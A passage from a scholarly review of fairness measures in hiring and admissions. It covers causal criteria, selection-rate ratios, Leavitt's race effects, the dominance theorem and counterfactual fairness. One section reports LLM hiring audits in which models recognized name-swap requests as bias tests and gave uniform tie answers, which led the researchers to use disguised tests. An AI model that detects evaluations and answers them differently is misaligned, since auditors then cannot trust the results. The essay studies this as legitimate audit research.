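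The method needs an identifiable decision maker. Greiner gave two examples of questions it cannot handle, the effect of gender on salaries nationwide and the effect of a candidate's race on an election. It also leaves out anything that happened before the decision maker perceived the trait. For the invented employer, it measures the interviewers' 10-point preference but not the 13 points that come from certificates. If the employer switches to the classifier that does not use religion as an input, the effect of perceived religion is zero, but the selection-rate ratio is 0.73.

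Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, object that perceptions are hard to separate too. A prosecutor who takes an arrested man to be Black may form beliefs about his income or criminal record as part of the same perception. Holding those beliefs constant therefore removes part of the effect of perceiving race. A researcher may have a good reason to do this, such as a view that prosecutors may properly consider criminal records, but this is a moral view about fair treatment, not a statistical requirement. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject experiments on discrimination, but they want researchers to state and defend what they take race to be and what they think equal treatment requires.

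### Intervening on names and other proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, move the intervention to a proxy, a consequence of the attribute, such as a name, that the analyst thinks should not affect the prediction. A predictor *R* shows no proxy discrimination if

P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*′))

for all values of the proxy *P*, where "do" means setting the proxy and letting its consequences follow.

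Leaving the name out of the predictor removes the name's effect only if the name affects none of the other inputs. Suppose a classifier scores applicants by their ratings from previous jobs. Past managers took 4 points off for names typical of the disadvantaged faith, and poorer schooling lowered its members' ratings by another 6 points. For simplicity, suppose all its members have such names and nobody else does. A classifier that ignores names still passes on the 4-point penalty. To remove it, the classifier must use the name and add 4 points. If the rating has weight *λ* and the name changes the rating by *β*, the name needs a weight of −*λβ*. Here *λ* = 1 and *β* = −4, so the weight is 4.

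The gap falls from 10 points to 6. An experimenter can change names, so this criterion meets Holland's demand. But the analyst needs a causal model to know how much of the low rating is due to the name. The analyst must also decide what counts as a proxy, and the mathematics allows a plaintiff to include schooling or an employer to leave out names. Kilbertus and colleagues' second criterion forbids any influence of the attribute except through variables that the analyst accepts. It still treats the attribute as a cause, so both objections apply to it.

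### What would remain after another change?

Studies of racial disparities often report a coefficient for race from a regression that adjusts for socioeconomic status. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, interpret this coefficient causally without imagining a change in anyone's race. They read it as the disparity that would remain if an intervention gave the groups the same socioeconomic status. Its meaning depends on when researchers measure status. Adjusting for childhood circumstances estimates the disparity that would remain if the groups had grown up in equal circumstances, while adjusting for adult income estimates what would remain if only their adult incomes were made equal.

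If a programme raised the share of certificate holders in the disadvantaged group from 42% to the advantaged group's 68%, the invented employer would hire 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 44% of the disadvantaged group. The gap in hiring rates would fall from 23 percentage points to 10 without anyone changing religion. This calculation assumes that certificates themselves improve an applicant's chances. If diligent people both earn certificates and interview well, the programme would narrow the gap less.

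Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to using such counterfactuals to test for discrimination. They doubt that we can tell whether a practice is discriminatory now by asking how Black people would be treated if Black and white families had the same socioeconomic circumstances. Their doubt is reasonable for so large a change, because it might alter what race means to an employer. It is weaker for a training programme in one city. Even there, the remaining 10 points are an estimate of the disparity the programme would not remove, and do not establish that the employer is at fault.

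### Must everything else stay equal?

Both sides of this dispute have usually assumed that an effect of race must be a comparison between people who are otherwise identical. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt 2026) rejects this assumption. It opens with a French study in which researchers sent employers applications from Muslims and Christians, all of Senegalese origin, to separate the effect of religion from that of origin. But the public debate in France was mainly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, so the study compared two people who were not typical of the groups at issue.

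Leavitt defines a family of effects. Let *y*(*a*, *v*) be the decision makers' average response to a person of group *a* with other traits *v*. At one extreme is the all-else-equal effect, which gives both groups the same mix of traits, *ρ*:

Σ [*y*(1, *v*) − *y*(0, *v*)] *ρ*(*v*).

At the other extreme is the within-race effect, which gives each group its own mix, *q*₁ or *q*₀:

Σ *y*(1, *v*) *q*₁(*v*) − Σ *y*(0, *v*) *q*₀(*v*).

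A researcher can also hold some traits equal and let others vary. All these effects are causal, because each compares how the same decision makers would respond to different people. An experiment can estimate any of them if it assigns the profiles at random and includes every relevant combination of traits. Which effect to estimate depends on what the researcher takes the category to be and which differences they think could justify unequal treatment.

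To show that the choice matters, Leavitt reanalysed an experiment in which Hispanic adults rated a fictional politician from 0 to 1. The politician was either Anglo or Hispanic and spoke some Spanish with either an American or a native accent. The weights came from real candidates for the House of Representatives who had advertised in Spanish:

| | American accent | Native accent |
| --- | --- | --- |
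| Share of Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Average rating, Anglo politician | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Share of Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |
| Average rating, Hispanic politician | 0.49 | 0.62 |

When the two politicians had the same accent, they received almost the same rating, so the all-else-equal effect is −0.01. With each group's usual accents, the Hispanic politician averaged 0.60 and the Anglo politician 0.50, so the within-race effect is 0.10. Only the within-race effect is statistically significant.

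Leavitt interprets the 0.10 as a preference for Hispanic candidates as they typically are, but it looks more like disparate impact, because an Anglo politician with a native accent did just as well. The respondents applied the same standard to both politicians, and that standard favoured the group that met it more often.

For the invented employer, if *v* is certificate status and each faith has its own share of certificates, the within-race effect is 54% − 31% = 23 points, exactly the parity gap, while the all-else-equal effect is 10 points. Leavitt's framework thus gives the parity gap a causal meaning without changing anyone's religion. The gap is the effect on the employer's decisions of considering applicants from one faith, with the characteristics they typically have, instead of applicants from the other. It does not identify the practice responsible, and ordinary hiring records lack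 the random assignment that makes the estimate reliable.

The experiment also supports Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's doubts about perception. The introduction to each recording stated the politician's race, but accent was still part of how respondents perceived it. When the Anglo politician spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35% of respondents took him to be Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke only English.

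### What name-swapping tests can find

Correspondence studies send employers matched applications under different names to estimate how a signal of race or sex affects a decision at one moment. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises two well-known ones. In Boston and Chicago, applications with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later study of about 83,000 applications to 108 large firms found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

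Gao and colleagues gave the same kind of test to 14 language models. They built 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real job advertisements. The profiles in each pair had the same education and work history and differed only in name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men, while most of the others favoured women.

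Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 reversed the bias. The study cannot test this explanation, and it includes only one model from before the supposed reversal.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five newer models about hiring, lending and medical triage. After correcting for multiple tests, they found no significant difference by race in any of their 36 planned comparisons. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points, with 56% of applicants shortlisted. They also found a weakness in the usual test, in which models rank applications that are identical except for racially distinctive names. The models always declared a tie, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked the purpose of such requests, the models described them as fairness or bias tests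 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised rankings, in which the applicants' qualifications varied. These showed no racial gap in hiring, but they were too imprecise to rule out a small penalty in lending or triage.

Even a perfect name-swapping test would miss most of the disparate impact at issue in *Griggs*, because both applications in a pair have the same qualifications. Duke Power could have treated every such pair identically while its diploma rule excluded a much larger share of Black workers. PopResume was designed to avoid this limitation. A test of the final decision can also miss bias that enters earlier, such as when a language model summarises a resume for a recruiter. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines that stage.

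### An audit of individual decisions

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) allows a direct comparison between the effects of swapping protected features and selection rates. The audit scores each person twice, once with their real record and once with the protected features set to the values for an advantaged group. It flags the decision if the second score falls on the other side of the cutoff. Only the classifier's inputs change, so the audit needs no assumption about what the person's life would have been like as a member of that group.

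Barach trained his own classifiers on the Adult income data and on COMPAS defendants, with the protected features as inputs. Despite the paper's title, he had no hiring data. For Adult, "hired" meant that the classifier predicted an income above $50,000, and each swap changed sex, race and age group together.

| | Adult | COMPAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions that the swap changed | 8.0% | 2.7% |
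| Rejected, but selected after the swap | 0.90% | 2.65% |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.078 (sex), 0.386 (race) | 0.645 (race) |
| Ratio after reversing every flagged decision | 0.449 (sex), 0.582 (race) | 0.703 (race) |

The COMPAS result is easier to interpret. Barach's figures imply that about 77% of white and 49% of Black defendants received the favourable prediction. Reversing the flagged decisions raises the Black rate by about 4 points, leaving most of the 27-point gap. The rest comes from other features that the swap does not change, such as prior offences. Reporting only that race changed 2.7% of decisions would give little idea of the disparity.

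On the Adult data, women's selection rate was less than a twelfth of men's, but fewer than 1% of decisions were rejections that the swap would reverse. That percentage is small partly because it is a share of all decisions, and the women whom the classifier selected made up only about 0.5% of them. In most of the flagged cases, the swap turned a selection into a rejection, probably because of age. Barach treats people over 40 as disadvantaged, but they tend to earn more in these data, so recoding them as younger lowers their scores. Reversing the flagged decisions therefore improves the ratio largely by rejecting men. By my calculation from the published figures, reversing all of them would cut men's selection rate from 18% to about 8% and raise women's from 1.4% to under 4%.

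Barach reports that the size of the score change identifies flagged decisions very accurately, but this is weak evidence for the method because the same two scores determine both the size of the change and the flag. He acknowledges that the audit measures how the classifier uses its inputs, not causation in the wider world, and that it misses any proxy the auditor does not list. The ratios after correction are still below 0.8 because education and working hours also differ between groups.

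### Measures that only sort people by group

Holland's objection and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to modular causes don't apply to measures that change the decision or the practice and use group membership only to sort the results. Counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness and the New York bail study all concern what would happen under a given decision, and a comparison of practices changes the employer's rule. For example, halving the weight that the classifier that ignores religion gives to certificates halves its gap, whether religion causes people to hold certificates, consists partly in the schooling that leads to them, or is merely associated with them.

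These measures still need a record of each person's group, and the result can depend on who made that record. An applicant's own answer may differ from what an employer perceives, as the ratings of the Anglo politician show. Measuring a gap between racial groups also leaves open Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's moral question of why that gap calls for a justification when a gap between people with different earlobes would not.

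## What happens when a measure becomes a rule for decisions?

An auditor can compute a selection-rate ratio after an employer has made its decisions. A developer can also build a program so that the ratio never falls below 0.8. The formula is the same, but the second use changes who gets the job, and Raghavan and Kim object mainly to that use.

Some developers use training software that searches for the most accurate program whose ratio of selection rates is at least 0.8. Many firms use a cruder method, in which they build a program, compare its selection rates, remove the inputs that contribute to any difference, and repeat until the program passes. Raghavan and Kim suspect that one motive is to stop plaintiffs from making the statistical showing that begins a lawsuit. They prefer the older practice of industrial psychologists, who compare versions of a test and weigh validity against impact.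 Software that enforces a ratio returns only one program, so a developer who would object to a program that relies heavily on applicants' colleges may never see the alternatives.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out what the most accurate program looks like under such a requirement. If *A* = 1 is the advantaged group, the program selects a person with record *x* when

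P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) > *c* + *λ*[P(*A* = 1 | *x*) − *k*],

where *c* is the ordinary cutoff, *λ* is the strength of the requirement and *k* is a constant. With *c* = *k* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.2, people whose records are 90% likely to come from the advantaged group face a cutoff of 0.58, while those whose records are 10% likely to face one of 0.42. If the program does not see group membership, a member of the disadvantaged group with an untypical record also faces the higher cutoff. The loss of accuracy depends on how closely the features that predict good work also predict group.

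### Passing without improving

Hardt and colleagues objected that a program can pass a comparison of selection rates while choosing well in group 1 and at random in group 2. With the base rates from the first confusion matrix, such a program could select half of each group, but 80% of those selected from group 1 would perform well, compared with 30% of those selected from group 2.

Developers must also guess who will apply. Raghavan and Kim point out that a program may pass a test on data from New York and fail it in Atlanta or Phoenix, and that a data set with the right racial mix may still have the wrong mix of education or experience. Sometimes it is unclear who counts as an applicant. If a recruiting platform recommends the ten best matches for a job from its stored profiles, the applicant pool might be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry, or everyone with suitable qualifications.

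This freedom makes the test easy to game. The employer in the first confusion matrix hired 50 of 100 people from group 1 and 38 of 100 from group 2, a ratio of 0.76. Suppose its software vendor adds five good workers from group 2 to the test data, and the program selects four of them. Group 2's rate becomes 42/105, or 40%, and the ratio rises to 0.80, although the program has not changed. A vendor worried about significance tests can instead use less data. A regulator could not easily prevent this by supplying a common data set, because programs require different inputs, such as video interviews or answers to a particular questionnaire.

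### Combining the tests

Raghavan and Kim would keep selection rates in audits before deployment and add three reports:

1. Predictive validity: how accurately the program predicts the outcome, at the cutoff the employer intends to use.
2. Differential validity: the same figures for each group.
3. Subgroup calibration: whether people with the same score have the same outcomes in each group.

The second report would expose the program that chooses at random in group 2. Selection rates remain useful because biased outcomes don't distort them. A program that reproduces supervisors' unfair ratings of group 2 could do well on all three reports, but its low selection rate for that group would still give the firm a reason to question it. Comparing selection rates can also lead a firm to look for an equally accurate program with less impact.

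The three reports require outcome data, which developers usually have only for people an employer has already hired, and these people may differ from future applicants. Raghavan and Kim therefore want firms to disclose their choices of data, pool, cutoff and outcome. They also oppose legal immunity for firms that pass an audit, since it would reward manipulation.

### The dominance theorem

Causal criteria can also make poor targets. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a college with a fixed number of places. Everyone with a say in admissions wants more graduates, and nobody objects to more students from an under-represented target group, but they disagree about how much diversity is worth. The value of admitting an applicant with record *x* is

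*u*(*x*) = P(*Y*(1) = 1 | *X* = *x*) + *λ* × (1 if the applicant is in the target group, 0 otherwise),

where *λ* is now the weight on diversity and can be any number from zero upwards. The theorem covers a wider class of preferences. It requires only that people agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group.

A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy, with no more than the permitted number of places, is better according to every one of these people. Suppose 1,100 people from each group apply for 960 places, and group 2 is the target group. Strong applicants have a 60% chance of graduating if admitted, and weak applicants have a 20% chance:

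| | Group 1, strong | Group 1, weak | Group 2, strong | Group 2, weak | Expected graduates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 825 | 275 | 275 | 825 | |
| Admitted, first policy | 500 | 0 | 220 | 240 | 480 |
| Admitted, second policy | 490 | 0 | 275 | 195 | 498 |

The first policy satisfies counterfactual equalized odds. In each group, it admits 55% of the applicants who would graduate and 36% of those who would not, and no policy that meets the criterion produces more graduates. But within group 2, it rejects 55 strong applicants while admitting 240 weak ones. The second policy produces 18 more graduates and admits 10 more students from group 2, so it is better for every value of *λ*.

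An efficient policy, meaning one that is not dominated, fills each group's places starting with its highest-ranked applicants. With two groups, the college needs two cutoffs, but once it chooses one, the number of places determines the other. Counterfactual equalized odds requires the groups to have equal admission rates both among applicants who would graduate and among those who would not. Choosing one cutoff can usually satisfy only one of these requirements. In this example, it can satisfy both only if there are exactly 1,200 places, apart from the trivial cases in which the college admits nobody or everybody.

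Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that such coincidences are negligible. For almost every distribution of applicants and outcomes, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" is a technical term here, and the exceptions are like the exact centre of a dartboard, which a randomly thrown dart has no chance of hitting. The proof assumes that applicants' values vary continuously, rather than taking only two levels as in the example. The result also holds for principal fairness and for path-specific fairness, which forbids the attribute to affect decisions along chosen paths and includes counterfactual fairness as a special case.

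### Admission by lottery

Counterfactual fairness can be even more restrictive. Suppose the college records only race and a test score, and that an applicant with any score might have had any other score as a member of the other group. The only counterfactually fair policy then admits everyone with the same probability. The proof has three steps:

1. Find the applicants with the highest chance of admission. Suppose they are members of group 1 with top scores, and their chance is 90%.
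2. They must also have had a 90% chance in group 2. That figure is an average over the scores they might have had there, and no score gives more than 90%, so every score in group 2 must give exactly 90%.
3. Every other member of group 1 would therefore have had a 90% chance in group 2, and so must have a 90% chance now.

The college could still use information that race does not influence. If it also recorded age, and age were unrelated to race, it could admit people by age alone.

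There is an exception when belonging to one group lowers everybody's score by the same number of points. The college can then set cutoffs that many points apart and select the best applicants from each group. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare, but many applied models of counterfactual fairness assume them. Whether the criterion allows selection by ability can therefore depend on how each person's score would change if their group were different, which no data can reveal.

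### The admissions simulation

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them from the target group, to a college that could admit half. The target group had fewer educational opportunities, which lowered its preparation and test scores. With *λ* = 1/4, belonging to the target group counted as much as a 25-percentage-point higher chance of graduating. The researchers computed the best policy under each of five causal criteria: counterfactual predictive parity, counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness, counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness. All five policies were strongly dominated, and the last two criteria required a lottery that gave every applicant a 50% chance of admission.

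The paper plots the results without listing totals, but the size of the loss can be roughly calculated from its equations. About 68% of the majority and 50% of the target group would graduate if admitted. The lottery admits about 16,700 members of the target group and produces about 31,000 graduates. Admitting the top-scoring 60% of the target group and 45% of the majority would bring in 20,000 members of the target group and produce roughly 38,000 graduates. The applicants are invented, so the simulation does not show how much a real college would lose.

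### Which assumptions matter?

The theorem requires exact equality. In the example with 960 places, the college could admit 510 strong applicants from group 1, and 275 strong and 175 weak applicants from group 2. This policy is efficient, and the groups' admission rates differ by only about 5 percentage points, both among those who would graduate and among those who would not. A rule that tolerated gaps of that size would allow it. In the later version of their article, Corbett-Davies and Goel say that the spirit of the criticism also applies to approximate constraints, but the theorem doesn't establish this. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) proposes testing for approximate fairness together with a minimum level of overall benefit.

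The theorem also leaves out some reasonable preferences. Someone might prefer the first policy in the table because they think future graduates from both groups deserve the same chance of admission, whatever the effect on graduation and diversity. People may also disagree about which applicants in a group are best. If one professor values likely graduates and another values musicians, fewer alternatives will please them both.

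The theorem also doesn't cover whether the better policy is lawful. The better policies generally need a separate cutoff for each group, and in 2023 the Supreme Court barred American colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. The loss from using one rule for everyone can be large. In an example in *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), policies that used group membership nearly eliminated one kind of inequality in benefit between groups, while policies that ignored it could do so only with a substantial loss to the decision maker.

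Finally, the college has to know who would graduate if admitted, including applicants like those it has always rejected. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are difficult to estimate. The college may be unable to identify a better policy even if one exists, and it may choose the wrong policy if it underestimates group 2's chances of graduating.

### Do statistical criteria have the same problem?

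Ordinary equalized odds also tends to rule out efficient policies, because it too imposes two equalities. Statistical parity and equal false positive rates each impose only one, so an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy them. In the example, statistical parity would mean admitting 480 people from each group. If the college admitted the strongest applicants in each group first, 494 of those admitted would graduate, so this policy would produce both more graduates and more diversity than the first policy in the table.

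Counterfactual predictive parity also imposes one equality, but Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that it leads to dominated policies in some common cases where the target group has a lower average graduation rate. The theorem therefore mainly separates criteria that impose one equality from those that impose several, rather than statistical criteria from causal ones.

*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) reports that the unavoidable loss of accuracy under counterfactual fairness depends on how strongly the outcome is related to the protected attribute. Earlier work had found a similar pattern for statistical criteria.

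### The defence of counterfactual fairness

Silva does not mention Nilforoshan and colleagues, but his 2024 note answers much of their criticism. He describes counterfactual fairness as a way of choosing which information a prediction may use. The criterion does not specify what the prediction should optimise, and a coin toss satisfies it. A college could predict first-year grades in a counterfactually fair way and then add other aims, such as a minimum intake of students from a particular background. He thinks anyone who expects the criterion alone to decide who gets a place has misunderstood it.

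This is a fair answer to the complaint that counterfactual fairness does not produce diversity. It helps a college less if its only useful information is a test score that race influences unpredictably, because a counterfactually fair prediction could not distinguish between applicants. It also does not defend anyone's claim to make counterfactually fair decisions, since adding other aims may make the decisions violate the criterion. Silva admits that the original paper's abstract used "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably.

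His other argument is about the outcome itself. If customers' prejudice makes a business owner more likely to default, a bank that predicts default accurately will reject the owner and pass on the effect of the prejudice. Silva suggests public funds or tax incentives could share the risk, and universities could help struggling students transfer to more suitable programmes. The dominance theorem takes each applicant's chance of success as given, so it cannot compare a new admissions rule with better support after admission.

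Rosenblatt and Witter propose preserving the order of individuals within each group instead. A policy that did this would not reject strong applicants from group 2 in favour of weak ones, as the first policy did. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) treats fairness measures as objectives rather than fixed constraints. It looks for policies that cannot be made fairer in both decisions and outcomes at once, then chooses among them.

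### Can a poor target still be a good diagnostic?

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject equal error rates both as a test for discrimination and as a target. The dominance theorem supports part of this view. Almost every efficient policy violates exact counterfactual equalized odds, while a lottery satisfies it, so knowing whether a policy meets this criterion is not enough to tell whether the policy is good.

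A diagnostic only has to identify cases worth investigating. Berkeley's 1973 admission gap led Bickel and colleagues to examine individual departments, although equal admission rates might have been a poor rule for Berkeley to adopt. A measure can therefore be a good diagnostic even if it is a bad target, provided someone investigates the cause of a bad result. The reverse is also possible. Silva says he and his colleagues intended counterfactual fairness for building predictions and had little interest in using it to diagnose existing outcomes.

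A measure loses much of its value as a diagnostic once developers optimize for it. If a developer adjusts a program until its selection-rate ratio reaches 0.8, finding that ratio in the same data shows only that the adjustment worked. An auditor would learn more by testing the program on actual applicants, or by using a measure that the developer had not targeted.
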